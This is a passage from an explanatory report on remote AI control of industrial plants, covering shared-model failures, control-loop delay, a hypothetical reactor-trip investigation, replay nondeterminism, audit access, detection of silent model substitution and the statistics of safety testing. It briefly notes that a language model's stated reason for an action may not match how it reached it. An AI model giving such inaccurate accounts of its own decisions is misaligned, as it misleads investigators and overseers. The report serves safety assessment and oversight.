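Shared software can also cause faults at many plants at once. Suppose fifty plants each run their own model, and each model has a 1% chance of a serious fault in any month. On average, one plant has a fault every two months, and a month with many faults is extremely unlikely. If all fifty share one model with the same 1% chance, the average number of faults is the same, but about once every eight years all fifty plants have the fault together. The provider would then have to help all of them at once. Sharing on this scale is realistic, since Kelvin's customer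 has used one AI control application on over 250 gas wells and is extending it to another 1,000.

Releasing an update to one plant first reduces this risk, especially for faults that appear immediately, such as a crash. It is less effective for a fault that appears only with a certain raw material, since the first plant may not use that material for months.

An intruder might tamper with the commands, the sensor readings or the model, or block the connection. Ali and colleagues list stolen credentials as one way cloud control can affect physical equipment, and warn that central services concentrate the points of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Security Guidance For Cloud-Hosted SCADA* reports a similar warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre about supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, the software operators use to watch and direct a plant.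 Moving such a system to the cloud connects it to the internet and changes its security boundaries.

Authenticating the sender protects the reactor against forged commands but not against false readings, because the genuine model may respond to false readings with a harmful command that passes authentication. Tampering still results in one of STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action, so the same analysis covers accidents and attacks.

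### When a command comes too early or too late

A correct command can become harmful just because it arrives late. Feedback works because the correction opposes the disturbance. If the correction arrives so late that the disturbance has already reversed, it makes the disturbance worse.

How much delay a loop can tolerate depends on two properties, which engineers define by imagining the disturbance as a wave:

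- **Crossover frequency** is the frequency at which a wave that has gone once around the loop comes back the same size. It indicates how fast the loop works. Its unit is radians per second, and a full cycle is 2π, or about 6.28, radians. A loop with a crossover frequency of 10 rad/s deals with disturbances that last less than a second, and one at 0.01 rad/s with disturbances that take about ten minutes.
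- **Phase margin** is how much further the correction could lag, at the crossover frequency, before it reinforced the disturbance. It is an angle, so a margin of 60 degrees is a sixth of a cycle, or about 1.05 radians.

A delay makes a wave lag by its frequency multiplied by the delay. Frazzoli (2010), in *Recitation 11*, a set of course notes from MIT, therefore subtracts crossover frequency × delay from the phase margin. The loop reaches its limit when nothing is left, which gives the formula that Lessard, in *Delay and delay margin*, derives:

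extra delay tolerated = phase margin (in radians) ÷ crossover frequency (in radians per second)

O'Reilly's textbook *Process Control* recommends a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, or about 1.05 radians. With that margin, a loop at 10 rad/s tolerates about 0.1 seconds of extra delay (1.05 ÷ 10), while a loop at 0.01 rad/s tolerates about 105 seconds (1.05 ÷ 0.01).

A model that updates every five minutes adds more delay than either loop can tolerate. The reading behind each command is fresh just after an update but 300 seconds old just before the next. Machine Design's *Sampling made simple* explains that holding a value between updates adds an average delay of half the interval, here 150 seconds. Lecture slides from Technion, an Israeli university, call this a classical rule of thumb. It is only a rough estimate when updates are this far apart, and uploading, queueing and computing add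 further delay.

The remote model therefore cannot replace the local controller, even in the slower loop. It can set targets for slow processes, as long as it also corrects slowly. A loop with a 150-second delay would need a crossover frequency of about 0.0035 rad/s, or one cycle every half hour, to keep half of a 60-degree phase margin.

The delay a system can tolerate also depends on how strongly its controller reacts. In one of Lessard's examples, making the controller react ten times as strongly cuts the tolerated delay from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3 seconds. An update that makes a model react more strongly can therefore make a previously harmless delay harmful, even if the network has not changed.

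In a simple example, the model must now hold the reactor at 80 °C. As before, the reactor's temperature closes 40% of the gap to the setpoint every five minutes. For every degree the reactor is off target, the model moves the setpoint three degrees from 80 °C, below it if the reactor is too hot and above it if the reactor is too cold. The last two readings were both 82 °C.

| Minutes from now | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
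|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature if the readings are current (°C) | 82.0 | 78.8 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| Temperature if the readings are five minutes old (°C) | 82.0 | 78.8 | 76.9 | 79.6 | 83.5 |

The rule settles the temperature near 80 °C when its readings are current, but makes it swing more and more widely when they are old. The permitted range of 70 to 90 °C would eventually stop the swing from growing, but would not end it. All four setpoints (74, 74, 83.6 and 89.4 °C) are within that range, so an engineer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

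### When a command lasts too long or stops too soon

A setpoint stays in force until something replaces it, so a missing command also makes the previous one last too long. The same failure can therefore appear in two rows of the analysis, one for missing commands and one for commands that last too long. Listing it twice is useful because the first row shows that the connection failed, and the second shows that a rule keeps old setpoints in force indefinitely.

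A safeguard can cause the opposite problem. For example, the fallback controller might take over after one missed message and lower the setpoint from 88 to 76 °C. If the reactor is in its second stage, this ends the warm period too soon and leaves unreacted material in the vessel. If the connection keeps dropping and returning, the setpoint may jump between the two values.

AWS had a comparable problem during its outage. An automatic health check tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so the results alternated between failing and healthy. The system repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back, which overloaded the health check. Engineers eventually switched off the automatic failover. This suggests that plants need to design the rule for returning control to the AI as carefully as the rule for taking it away.

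### Lost production and danger to people

Both outages raised concerns about factories, but the documented effect was lost production. *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage* (Jin and Sriram, 2024) cites a Business Insider report that Tesla stopped some lines in Texas and Nevada after the CrowdStrike update and sent some workers home early. An internal email that Reuters reviewed listed "manufacturing devices" among the crashed equipment.

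The AWS outage had less visible effects on manufacturing. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Amazon's AWS outage exposes automotive production's digital vulnerability* found no immediate, widespread reports of car plants stopping, even though Volkswagen's production platform on AWS connects 43 sites. The article attributes this to local computing in the plants and to the outage beginning at night in North America. It also suggests that manufacturers may handle such disruptions without disclosing them.

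According to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, a ransomware attack in 2025 also forced Jaguar Land Rover to shut down production lines, with estimated economic losses of $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion.

These incidents are failures of ordinary software and security. None is a public case of a remote AI controller injuring someone, or even sending a harmful command, so they are weak evidence about how often AI control endangers people.

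How dangerous an outage is depends largely on the process. A car assembly line that stops will usually stay at rest, so the manufacturer may lose only a shift of production. In a chemical reactor, the chemicals can keep reacting after the computers fail and still need cooling, so an outage could be a safety problem if the cooling depends on the cloud.

### What AI adds to the risks of remote control

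Most of these risks are not specific to AI. Conventional remote control also suffers from lost connections, bad sensors, conflicting commands and intruders, and the delay formula is the same whatever software chooses the command. Engineers therefore already have methods for many of these problems, including local fallback control and staged updates.

The first risk AI adds is that a model can send a harmful command even when the sensors, network and server are all working. It may output 88 °C because the raw material differs from anything in its training data, or because the plant has changed since the model was trained. A conventional formula can also be wrong, but an engineer can usually work out beforehand which readings would make it produce 88 °C.

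A learned model tends to use far more inputs than a local controller, so an error in an instrument once used only for monthly reports can change a reactor's temperature.

Finally, the model's behaviour can change without anyone deciding on a new rule. In the two commercial buildings, the team retrained the neural networks every day. Conventional software usually changes because a programmer edits it, and other engineers can read the edit. Retraining changes thousands of numerical weights at once, and a harmful change may show up only in certain conditions. If a working model sends a bad setpoint, there may be no failed part to find, whereas engineers can usually use the network log to identify the failed link after a lost connection.

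## Why is it hard to find out afterwards why the system acted?

Suppose the remote model raises the example reactor's temperature setpoint from 82 to 88 °C at 02:10. At 02:40 the temperature reaches 110 °C, and the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down. Before restarting it, the plant's owner wants to know what happened, whether the model would return 88 °C again from the same data, and why it returned that value. These questions need different evidence, and the owner can answer only the first from the logs, even if they are complete.

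### Reconstructing the night

Suppose the logs give this sequence:

- 02:09: The gateway uploads 300 readings, including a laboratory analysis of the raw material.
- 02:10: The model returns 88 °C. The local command check finds that this is between 70 and 90 °C and passes it, and the setpoint changes.
- 02:15 to 02:30: The model runs four more times and returns 88 °C each time.
- 02:20: The reactor is at 87 °C.
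- 02:25: The temperature passes 88 °C, and the local controller opens the coolant valve fully.
- 02:31: An operator lowers the setpoint to 76 °C. The valve is already fully open, so nothing changes.
- 02:40: The temperature reaches 110 °C, and the reactor trips.

A readable process model helps explain the trip. If the reactor closes 40% of the gap to its temperature setpoint every five minutes, it should have been at 85.8 °C at 02:20 and only 87.7 °C at 02:40. The new setpoint therefore cannot by itself explain the trip. The reaction must have given off heat faster than the cooling could remove it. The laboratory's files support this, since they show that the new raw material was unusually reactive. They also show that the analysis uploaded at 02:09 described the previous batch.

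The investigator now understands the process fairly well but knows little about the model. The old analysis may have led the model to choose 88 °C, or the model may have chosen it anyway.

Even this much requires records from several companies. They include the integrator, which connects the AI to the plant's control system.

| Record | What it shows about the trip | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
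| Data as the model received them | The analysis came from the previous batch | AI vendor; the plant, if its gateway keeps copies |
| Clock times | The order of commands and manual changes | Every party, each on its own clock |
| Model version and settings | Which model an investigator should run again | AI vendor; cloud provider for the hardware |
| Output | The model returned 88 °C | AI vendor; the plant on arrival |
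| Result of the local command check | The value passed, and under which rule | Plant or integrator |
| Value written | The local controller received 88 °C | Plant |
| Controller response | The valve was fully open from 02:25 | Plant |
| Operator actions | Someone lowered the setpoint at 02:31 | Plant |

CISA recommends logging the AI's inputs and outputs with time stamps, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without a separate identity, the changes at 02:10 and 02:31 might both appear under one shared account. CISA also wants cloud contracts to cover audit capabilities, and notes that regulators may require an audit trail.

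The exact input the system acted on is easy to lose. A plant's archive might hold a reading for every minute while the gateway uploads five-minute averages. The laboratory might also correct the archive the next morning, which would put the corrected analysis next to a decision made without it. The gateway can prevent this by keeping a copy of every message it sends. The copies need little storage, since 300 readings of 8 bytes every five minutes come to about 250 megabytes a year.

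Mismatched clocks can also obscure the order of events. If the vendor's clock differs from the plant's by two minutes, an investigator cannot tell whether a command stamped 02:30 arrived before or after the operator's change at 02:31. If it arrived after, it could have overwritten the operator's 76 °C. The plant can prevent this by numbering all setpoint changes and timestamping them with one local clock.

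### Running the decision again

The obvious next step is to give the model the 02:09 data again. If it outputs exactly 88 °C, the log probably contains everything that determined the output, and the investigator can start changing one input at a time. But a replay can fail for several reasons.

The vendor may no longer have the model that was running when the system acted. If the model were retrained daily, as in the two commercial buildings, investigators who started a week after an incident would find a model seven versions newer. To let them examine the original, the vendor has to keep each old version and the software that ran it.

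A version name may also be too vague. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company mistakenly sent some requests for its language model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed its load. The peak on Amazon's cloud platform was 0.18%. A customer's log would have named Sonnet 4 in every case, so a useful record also has to identify the server's configuration.

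Some of the model's context may be missing from the request. A controller might remember readings from earlier in the batch. A language model usually also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider adds to each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A plant that logged only its own messages could not replay a decision made under a modified system prompt.

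Randomness is sometimes deliberate. Engineers usually set language models to pick randomly among several probable continuations, so the same question can produce different answers. A controller can also experiment, as the one in the two buildings did. If the reactor's model worked that way, the 88 °C setting might have been an experiment. The log would have to mark such decisions and record the random number behind each one.

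### Why identical requests can give different outputs

Replaying a decision can give a different result even with the same model, the same input and no deliberate randomness. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. Neural networks perform enormous numbers of additions, and servers order them for speed, so the order can differ between runs.

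*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation in a model's answers to how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added during the calculation. The company sent one question to a language model 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words), then 992 continued one way and 8 another.

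The hardware can also affect a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In the worst case, one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The variation almost disappeared when the calculations used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format. One pair of runs shows how the differences arise. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two runs therefore chose different words, and the model generated the rest of each answer from different preceding text.

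These experiments used language models. A small network that outputs a temperature directly should be less affected, since rounding might only change 88.0000 to 88.0001. But many controllers score a list of candidates and pick the best, as the software in the two buildings did. If 82 and 88 °C score almost equally well, a rounding error can change which one the controller picks.

Engineers can remove much of this variation, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected their order, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. The results can still change with the hardware or software version. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists processor models, drivers and library updates as causes. A vendor therefore has to preserve the whole set-up.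 A verifier can then run the model again and check for an exact match, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

A plant that sends one request every five minutes could easily tolerate the slower calculation, but the vendor may be less willing to slow down a server that many customers share. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes guaranteeing exactly repeatable results only for requests that need them, such as safety audits. Control decisions seem to be obvious candidates, but the vendor would have to apply the guarantee when the system first makes the decision, because nobody knows then whether it will be investigated.

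An investigator who cannot reproduce the decision exactly can rerun the model on the logged data 100 times. If 97 runs return 88 °C, then 88 °C was the model's normal response to those data. If only two do, the output at 02:10 was probably unusual, or the log lacks something that influenced it.

An investigation can also fail when the investigators have full access to the system. Another of Anthropic's faults came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. The fault sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token. It appeared and disappeared with unrelated details, including whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. Anthropic suspected that the fault had affected Sonnet 4 but could not reproduce it there, and removed the change as a precaution. Anthropic built the model and ran the servers, so a plant that does neither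 should expect that it will sometimes be unable to reproduce a fault.

### What explanations of a decision can show

Even if the replay works and returns 88 °C, the investigator still has to find out why the system produced that value. Engineers have several kinds of tools for this, but different tools can give conflicting explanations.

A feature attribution divides the output among the inputs. It might attribute 4 °C of the 6 °C increase to the raw-material analysis, 1.5 °C to the cooling water's temperature and 0.5 °C to everything else. An investigator would then have good reason to look at the analysis first. But the division depends on the method as well as the model. Suppose a model adds 6 °C whenever either of two thermometers shows cold cooling water, and both do. Changing one reading at a time leaves the output at 88 °C, so a method that does this assigns nothing to either thermometer.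 Another common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages their effects, which assigns 3 °C to each thermometer. Both calculations are correct, but the first could lead an investigator to ignore the thermometers.

A counterfactual shows how the output would have differed if an input had been different. The obvious one to try in this investigation is the correct analysis of the new raw material. If the model then returns 76 °C, the old analysis made the difference, and the plant should repair its data supply. If the model still returns 88 °C, correcting the data would not have helped. This is more informative than the attribution because it tests a specific and realistic alternative.

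Software can also search for the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the AI's output, but it may find one that could not occur, such as a higher coolant flow with the valve and the pressure unchanged. Even a realistic change shows only how the AI's output would have differed. Working out whether the reactor would still have tripped at 76 °C requires a model of the reactor.

A language model can generate a reason for its action, such as "I raised the temperature to shorten the second stage." It generates this sentence in the same way as any other text, so the sentence may not describe the calculation that led to 88 °C. CISA warns that AI can produce plausible but false responses. The investigator can test the stated reason by changing the fact it mentions. If the model still returns 88 °C when the reactor is in its first stage, the second stage did not determine the setpoint.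 If the setpoint changes, the reason is more credible, but the model may have left out other influences.

Explanation tools can narrow a search without finishing it, as AI systems already in industrial use illustrate. An attribution could have shown that the early networks in the two commercial buildings ignored the proposed actions, because it would have given those actions almost no credit. When the chiller's sensor was faulty, an attribution might have pointed to the chiller's temperature reading, but an engineer would still have had to compare two thermometers to discover that they disagreed.

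At the chemical plant in Yokkaichi, engineers retrained the model when they found an action hard to explain. This probably removed some strange behaviour, but the engineers were checking whether they could think of a reason for an action, and that reason may differ from how the model arrived at it.

Opinions differ on how soon better tools for explaining AI decisions will arrive. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026), writing from the research department of the automation company ABB, describe explainable AI as maturing quickly and expect most new industrial AI products to include it. CISA recommends exploring these tools but questions whether they are adequate. Its caution seems more appropriate for an accident investigation, where a convincing but wrong explanation could leave the real fault in place.

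Tan and Hoffmann also explain that plants cannot simply return to readable physical models, because a detailed model of every machine would cost too much and plants often fail to update their engineering data after an overhaul. Yet industrial customers are used to systems that behave the same way for five to ten years or more, and plant staff will switch off software the first time it produces a false output they can't explain. An unexplained trip could therefore end an AI project even if the model was not at fault.

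### How much an outside investigator may see

Replay and explanation both depend on what the vendor lets an investigator examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access, each of which would let an investigator do different work on the reactor case.

With black-box access, the investigator can send inputs and observe outputs. This is enough to test how the system responds to the correct raw-material analysis, provided the vendor still runs the same version.

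White-box access also gives investigators the model's weights, the intermediate values it computes, and its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. Investigators can use these to search for dangerous inputs far more efficiently than by trial and error, and to check whether an explanation matches the calculation. For example, they could look for other raw materials that would lead the model to output 88 °C.

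Outside-the-box access covers the development records, such as code, documentation, training data and internal test results. In the reactor case, these records may be the most useful evidence. If the training data contain no batch as reactive as this one, the investigator has a likely reason for the bad setpoint without having to interpret the model's weights. The test results might also show that the vendor already knew of the weakness.

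Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors can scrutinize a system much more thoroughly with access to its internals and development records than with its outputs alone, and that they should disclose what access they had. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, meaning the ability to query the system and see its outputs, as the minimum for an audit. It argues that outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves, while documents may describe it wrongly, and that auditors can easily repeat the queries. The two positions are compatible because the minimum may not be enough. However, output tests are evidence about the accident only if the tested model is the one that ran at 02:10.

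Outside auditors rarely get more than the minimum access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers the leading AI companies, describes access to internals, source code and training data as "currently highly limited", and says that access in general still depends on the developer's discretion. A plant operator may be able to get more access than a public auditor by negotiating before buying the system, when the vendor has more reason to agree than it would after an accident.

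Vendors have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that overly broad access can damage a company's competitive position or help attackers exploit weaknesses. An intruder with a copy of the reactor's model could search for false sensor readings that make it return 90 °C. If the vendor trained the model on data from fifty plants, the training records also contain the other plants' production secrets. A vendor's own staff may face limits too. Anthropic's privacy controls kept its engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed to find faults.

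Many of these concerns are about copying, so they do not justify refusing every inspection. An independent investigator could examine the model on the vendor's premises under a confidentiality agreement and report only findings about the trip. The plant would have to trust the investigator's judgement, but it would no longer depend on the vendor's account alone.

### Detecting a model that has changed

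An investigator also has to establish whether the model running at 02:10 was the one the plant had approved. This is fairly simple if the model runs on site. The plant computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and compares it with the hash of the approved file. With a remote model, the plant doesn't have the file, so it has to rely on other methods. All of these checks test only the model's identity, so they would not detect a bad setpoint produced by the approved model.

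The easiest safeguard is version pinning, in which the plant requests a specific, named version and the vendor promises not to replace it. This prevents planned updates from reaching the plant unannounced, and it requires little beyond the vendor's effort to keep old versions running. However, the plant has to trust the vendor to keep its promise, and a fixed version name would not have revealed Anthropic's routing error.

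Unannounced changes seem to be fairly common among language models. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) every hour, over more than four months in all. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months, but could not confirm them. Two providers did not reply to questions about earlier suspected changes, and two others declined to give details. The rates varied widely, with no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A plant that builds an agent on a general language model could depend on one of these services, although they are not industrial controllers themselves.

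Signed records provide better evidence after an accident. The vendor attaches a digital signature to each output, together with fingerprints of the input, the model file and the settings. Nobody can alter the record without detection, and the vendor cannot deny having issued it. Signing adds almost no overhead per decision. However, a signature proves only who issued the record, so if the software misidentifies an unapproved version as the approved one, it will still sign the incorrect record.

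A plant can check the vendor's statement by comparing outputs over time. Chauvin and colleagues sent a model a single letter, recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens, and compared averages because the probabilities fluctuate. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at one OpenAI model's prices, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares whole answers. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace supplied the probabilities. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new server software, and a dishonest provider could recognise the test and answer it with the old model.

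In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without needing probabilities. They use the same near-ties between answers that make replay difficult, because a tiny change in the model can change which answer it gives. To find inputs that produce near-ties, they send random inputs three times each, with the model's randomness at its lowest setting, and keep those that produce more than one answer. Later checks with these inputs cost about a thirtieth as much as comparable earlier tests that use outputs alone.

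The reactor's model returns a number, so its plant could use a simpler version. Every night, the plant could send the model the same sets of old readings, made to look like real requests, and compare the setpoints with the approved model's. The results must never reach the local controller. If a change affects 2% of situations, 50 randomly chosen sets of readings have a 64% chance of including at least one affected case, and 200 have a 98% chance. A change that affects only one rare raw material could still go unnoticed.

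Providers can also replace the model for only some requests, for instance to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) shows that one established test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a substitute. Newer methods do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusts for the settings that honest providers vary, then scores each answer by how unlikely it would be from the advertised model. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of the 16 setups tested, for less than $0.16 in fees and a few minutes of computing. In one of the other setups, it almost never detected an older release of the same model, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, and the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based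 Uniformity Test* (2025) likewise requires the auditor to hold a faithful reference copy. A plant that uses a proprietary model would have to ask an independent party to hold the copy.

In hardware attestation, a protected part of the server's processor measures the software as it loads and signs the resulting fingerprint with a key from the chip's manufacturer. If the measurement includes the model file, the plant can refuse commands from any server whose fingerprint does not match the approved one. This would catch many model replacements that a signature from the vendor's ordinary software would miss. The vendor needs suitable hardware, and someone has to approve a new fingerprint after every routine security patch. The plant must also trust the chip's manufacturer and design. A matching fingerprint does not show that the data were correct or that the server passed them to the right model.

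Cryptographic proofs could remove much of the plant's need to trust the provider. The provider would send each output with a mathematical proof that a specific model had computed it from a specific input. The plant could verify the proof without seeing the weights, which would also protect the vendor's secrets. But these proofs can take a long time to compute. According to Chauvin and colleagues, a system called zkLLM needs several minutes to prove one result from a language model with 13 billion weights, which could use up the whole five minutes between the reactor's setpoints. They also describe TOPLOC, which needs less computation because it checks a compact fingerprint of the calculation, but it still requires the provider's cooperation. Proofs might become practical sooner for a controller with many thousands of weights, which is far smaller than the models these systems usually check.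 The plant could also accept the setpoint at once and check the proof later, which would help an investigator but would not stop a bad command in time.

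## Can testing show that it is safe enough?

Testing can show how well a remote model performs in the tested conditions, but on its own it can rarely show that dangerous failures are uncommon enough for a hazardous plant. The main obstacle is time, because engineers need to observe several million hours of operation to get direct evidence that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a million hours.

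### How long a plant would have to wait

If the reactor's model fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ times per hour, the probability of seeing no dangerous failure in T hours is e^(−λT). A dangerous failure here means a setpoint, or a missing setpoint, that would overheat the reactor.

After T hours without a dangerous failure, the engineers can ask which failure rates would have made that result unlikely. The usual threshold for "unlikely" is 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so

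95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3/T.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To bring the bound down to one failure in a million hours, T has to be 3 million hours, which is 342 years at one plant or 3.4 years at 100 plants. A single dangerous failure during the test raises that to about 4.7 million hours. By the same rule, four years without a model-related problem at the ENEOS column could not rule out one every 16 months.

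*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% means a system with a failure rate above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the engineers knew before testing.

Two papers from 1993 made the original argument about software in general. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait over a million years, on average, for one copy to fail, or 114 years for the first failure among 10,000 copies. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini) calculates that someone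 with no prior knowledge of a program, who has watched it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that show up often early on, and the remaining faults take much longer to appear.

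### When the hours stop counting

The rule of three assumes that the model stays the same, that it works in similar conditions throughout, and that someone notices every dangerous failure. Remote AI can break all of these assumptions.

If the vendor retrains the model every month and the engineers treat each version as a new system, each version accumulates about 730 hours of operation at each plant before the next one replaces it.

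| Plants that share the version | Failure-free hours in one month | 95% upper bound at each plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 730 | One dangerous failure every 10 days |
| 100 | 73,000 | One every 2.8 years |
| 4,110 | 3 million | One every 114 years (a million hours) |

Starting again from zero seems justified, even though most retraining probably changes little. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty repair can make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that engineers seem able to gain confidence in a repair only by running the program for a long time afterwards. Their point applies at least as strongly to a neural network, because retraining changes thousands of weights at once.

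Pooling hours from many plants also works only if the plants face the same difficulties. A hundred reactors that all use a mild raw material provide almost no evidence about reactors that use a reactive one. A reactor's 288 daily decisions are also not 288 separate trials, because many concern the same batch. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work in which even small departures from independent outcomes significantly affected reliability estimates.

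A failure can go unnoticed if it causes no harm. The model might choose 88 °C for a reactive batch on a night when unusually cold cooling water prevents an accident, and unless someone reviews that decision, it counts as a success. Failures that are noticed can also be recorded in too little detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses the example of a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log counts failures without recording their type, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously. A plant would have the same problem if it recorded needlessly cool setpoints and dangerously hot ones both as "model errors".

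### Adding what engineers already know

A common reply to the 1993 papers is that engineers never start from complete ignorance. Bayesian methods combine their prior confidence in a system with the test results. But the standard calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could justify the full set.

Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the engineers state only what they can defend. For the reactor, they might be 80% confident, before any live testing, that the failure rate is at most one in ten million hours. The calculation then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. If the prior confidence is θ, the design goal ε and the highest acceptable rate p, the confidence after T failure-free hours is at least

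θe^(−εT) ÷ [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)].

With ε at one in ten million hours and p at one in a million, reaching 95% confidence takes the following amounts of testing:

| Prior confidence | Failure-free hours needed | Years at one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 373 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 197 |
| 90% | 0.8 million | 95 |

Prior confidence therefore shortens the test considerably, but one plant still cannot finish it. The conclusion also depends mostly on that prior confidence. Littlewood and Strigini accepted Bayesian reasoning but objected that, to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program will probably run for a million, an engineer essentially has to believe it already. A belief that strong needs a scientific basis. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for that basis in simple protective subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, rather than in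 the learned model.

Bayesian methods can also carry over some of the evidence after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has operated safely in winter and now has to operate in summer. If we assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios in this example replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter evidence grows.

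The car's software stays the same in that example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. If the vendor retrained a reactor model, the engineers would also need a reason to believe the new version is no worse, and the fact that it was trained on more data is a weak reason.

### Why years of plant data can mislead

Training and testing the model on a plant's past readings is a problem, even if there are ten years of them, because another controller was running the plant the whole time.

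Suppose each 1 °C rise in cooling water temperature warms the reactor by 1 °C, and each extra percentage point of coolant valve opening cools it by 0.5 °C. The table shows what the plant's archive would contain under a controller that cancels all of this disturbance and under one that cancels only three quarters of it.

| Cooling water (°C) | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opening, complete correction (%) | 36 | 40 | 44 | 48 |
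| Reactor, complete correction (°C) | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Valve opening, weaker correction (%) | 37 | 40 | 43 | 46 |
| Reactor, weaker correction (°C) | 79.5 | 80 | 80.5 | 81 |

When the valve fully corrects for a change in water temperature, it moves by 12 points and the reactor's temperature does not change, so a model could learn that the valve does nothing. Adding the water temperature to the data does not help, because the valve and the water temperature always change together. The records fit equally well if both have no effect or if both have ten times their real effect.

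Weaker correction is worse, because the reactor is then hottest when the valve is most open, and a model that looks only at those two columns would learn that coolant heats the reactor. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to analysing process data, warns of such sign changes and refers to a distillation example. More sophisticated methods can fail too. According to *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013), most standard algorithms of the type it reviews give biased estimates from data collected under feedback, because the controller's moves are correlated with the noise. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes a related problem for neural networks.

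Testing on the same archive would not expose the mistake, because a model that always predicts 80 °C is perfectly accurate on the complete-correction data. The error appears only when someone uses the model to choose valve positions. The early networks in the two commercial buildings had this weakness.

The usual remedy is a step test. Engineers open the valve from 40 to 44% while the water stays at 20 °C, and see the reactor cool by 2 °C. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) notes that data for plant models typically come from such dedicated tests. But nobody will run a step test near 110 °C, and the archive contains almost no dangerous states either. Five years of five-minute readings give about 526,000 snapshots. If the reactor twice spent 20 minutes above 100 °C, only eight snapshots show those temperatures. A model could be wrong about all eight and still be right about more than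 99.99% of the snapshots.

### Simulators and hardware tests

A simulator can quickly create the dangerous states that the archive lacks. Three million hours of reactor operation contain 36 million setpoint decisions. If a computer needed a tenth of a second to simulate each decision and the five minutes after it, the test would take 42 days.

Butler and Finelli acknowledged this exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. But they doubted it would help often, because slow systems tend to need more computing for each input, and because checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

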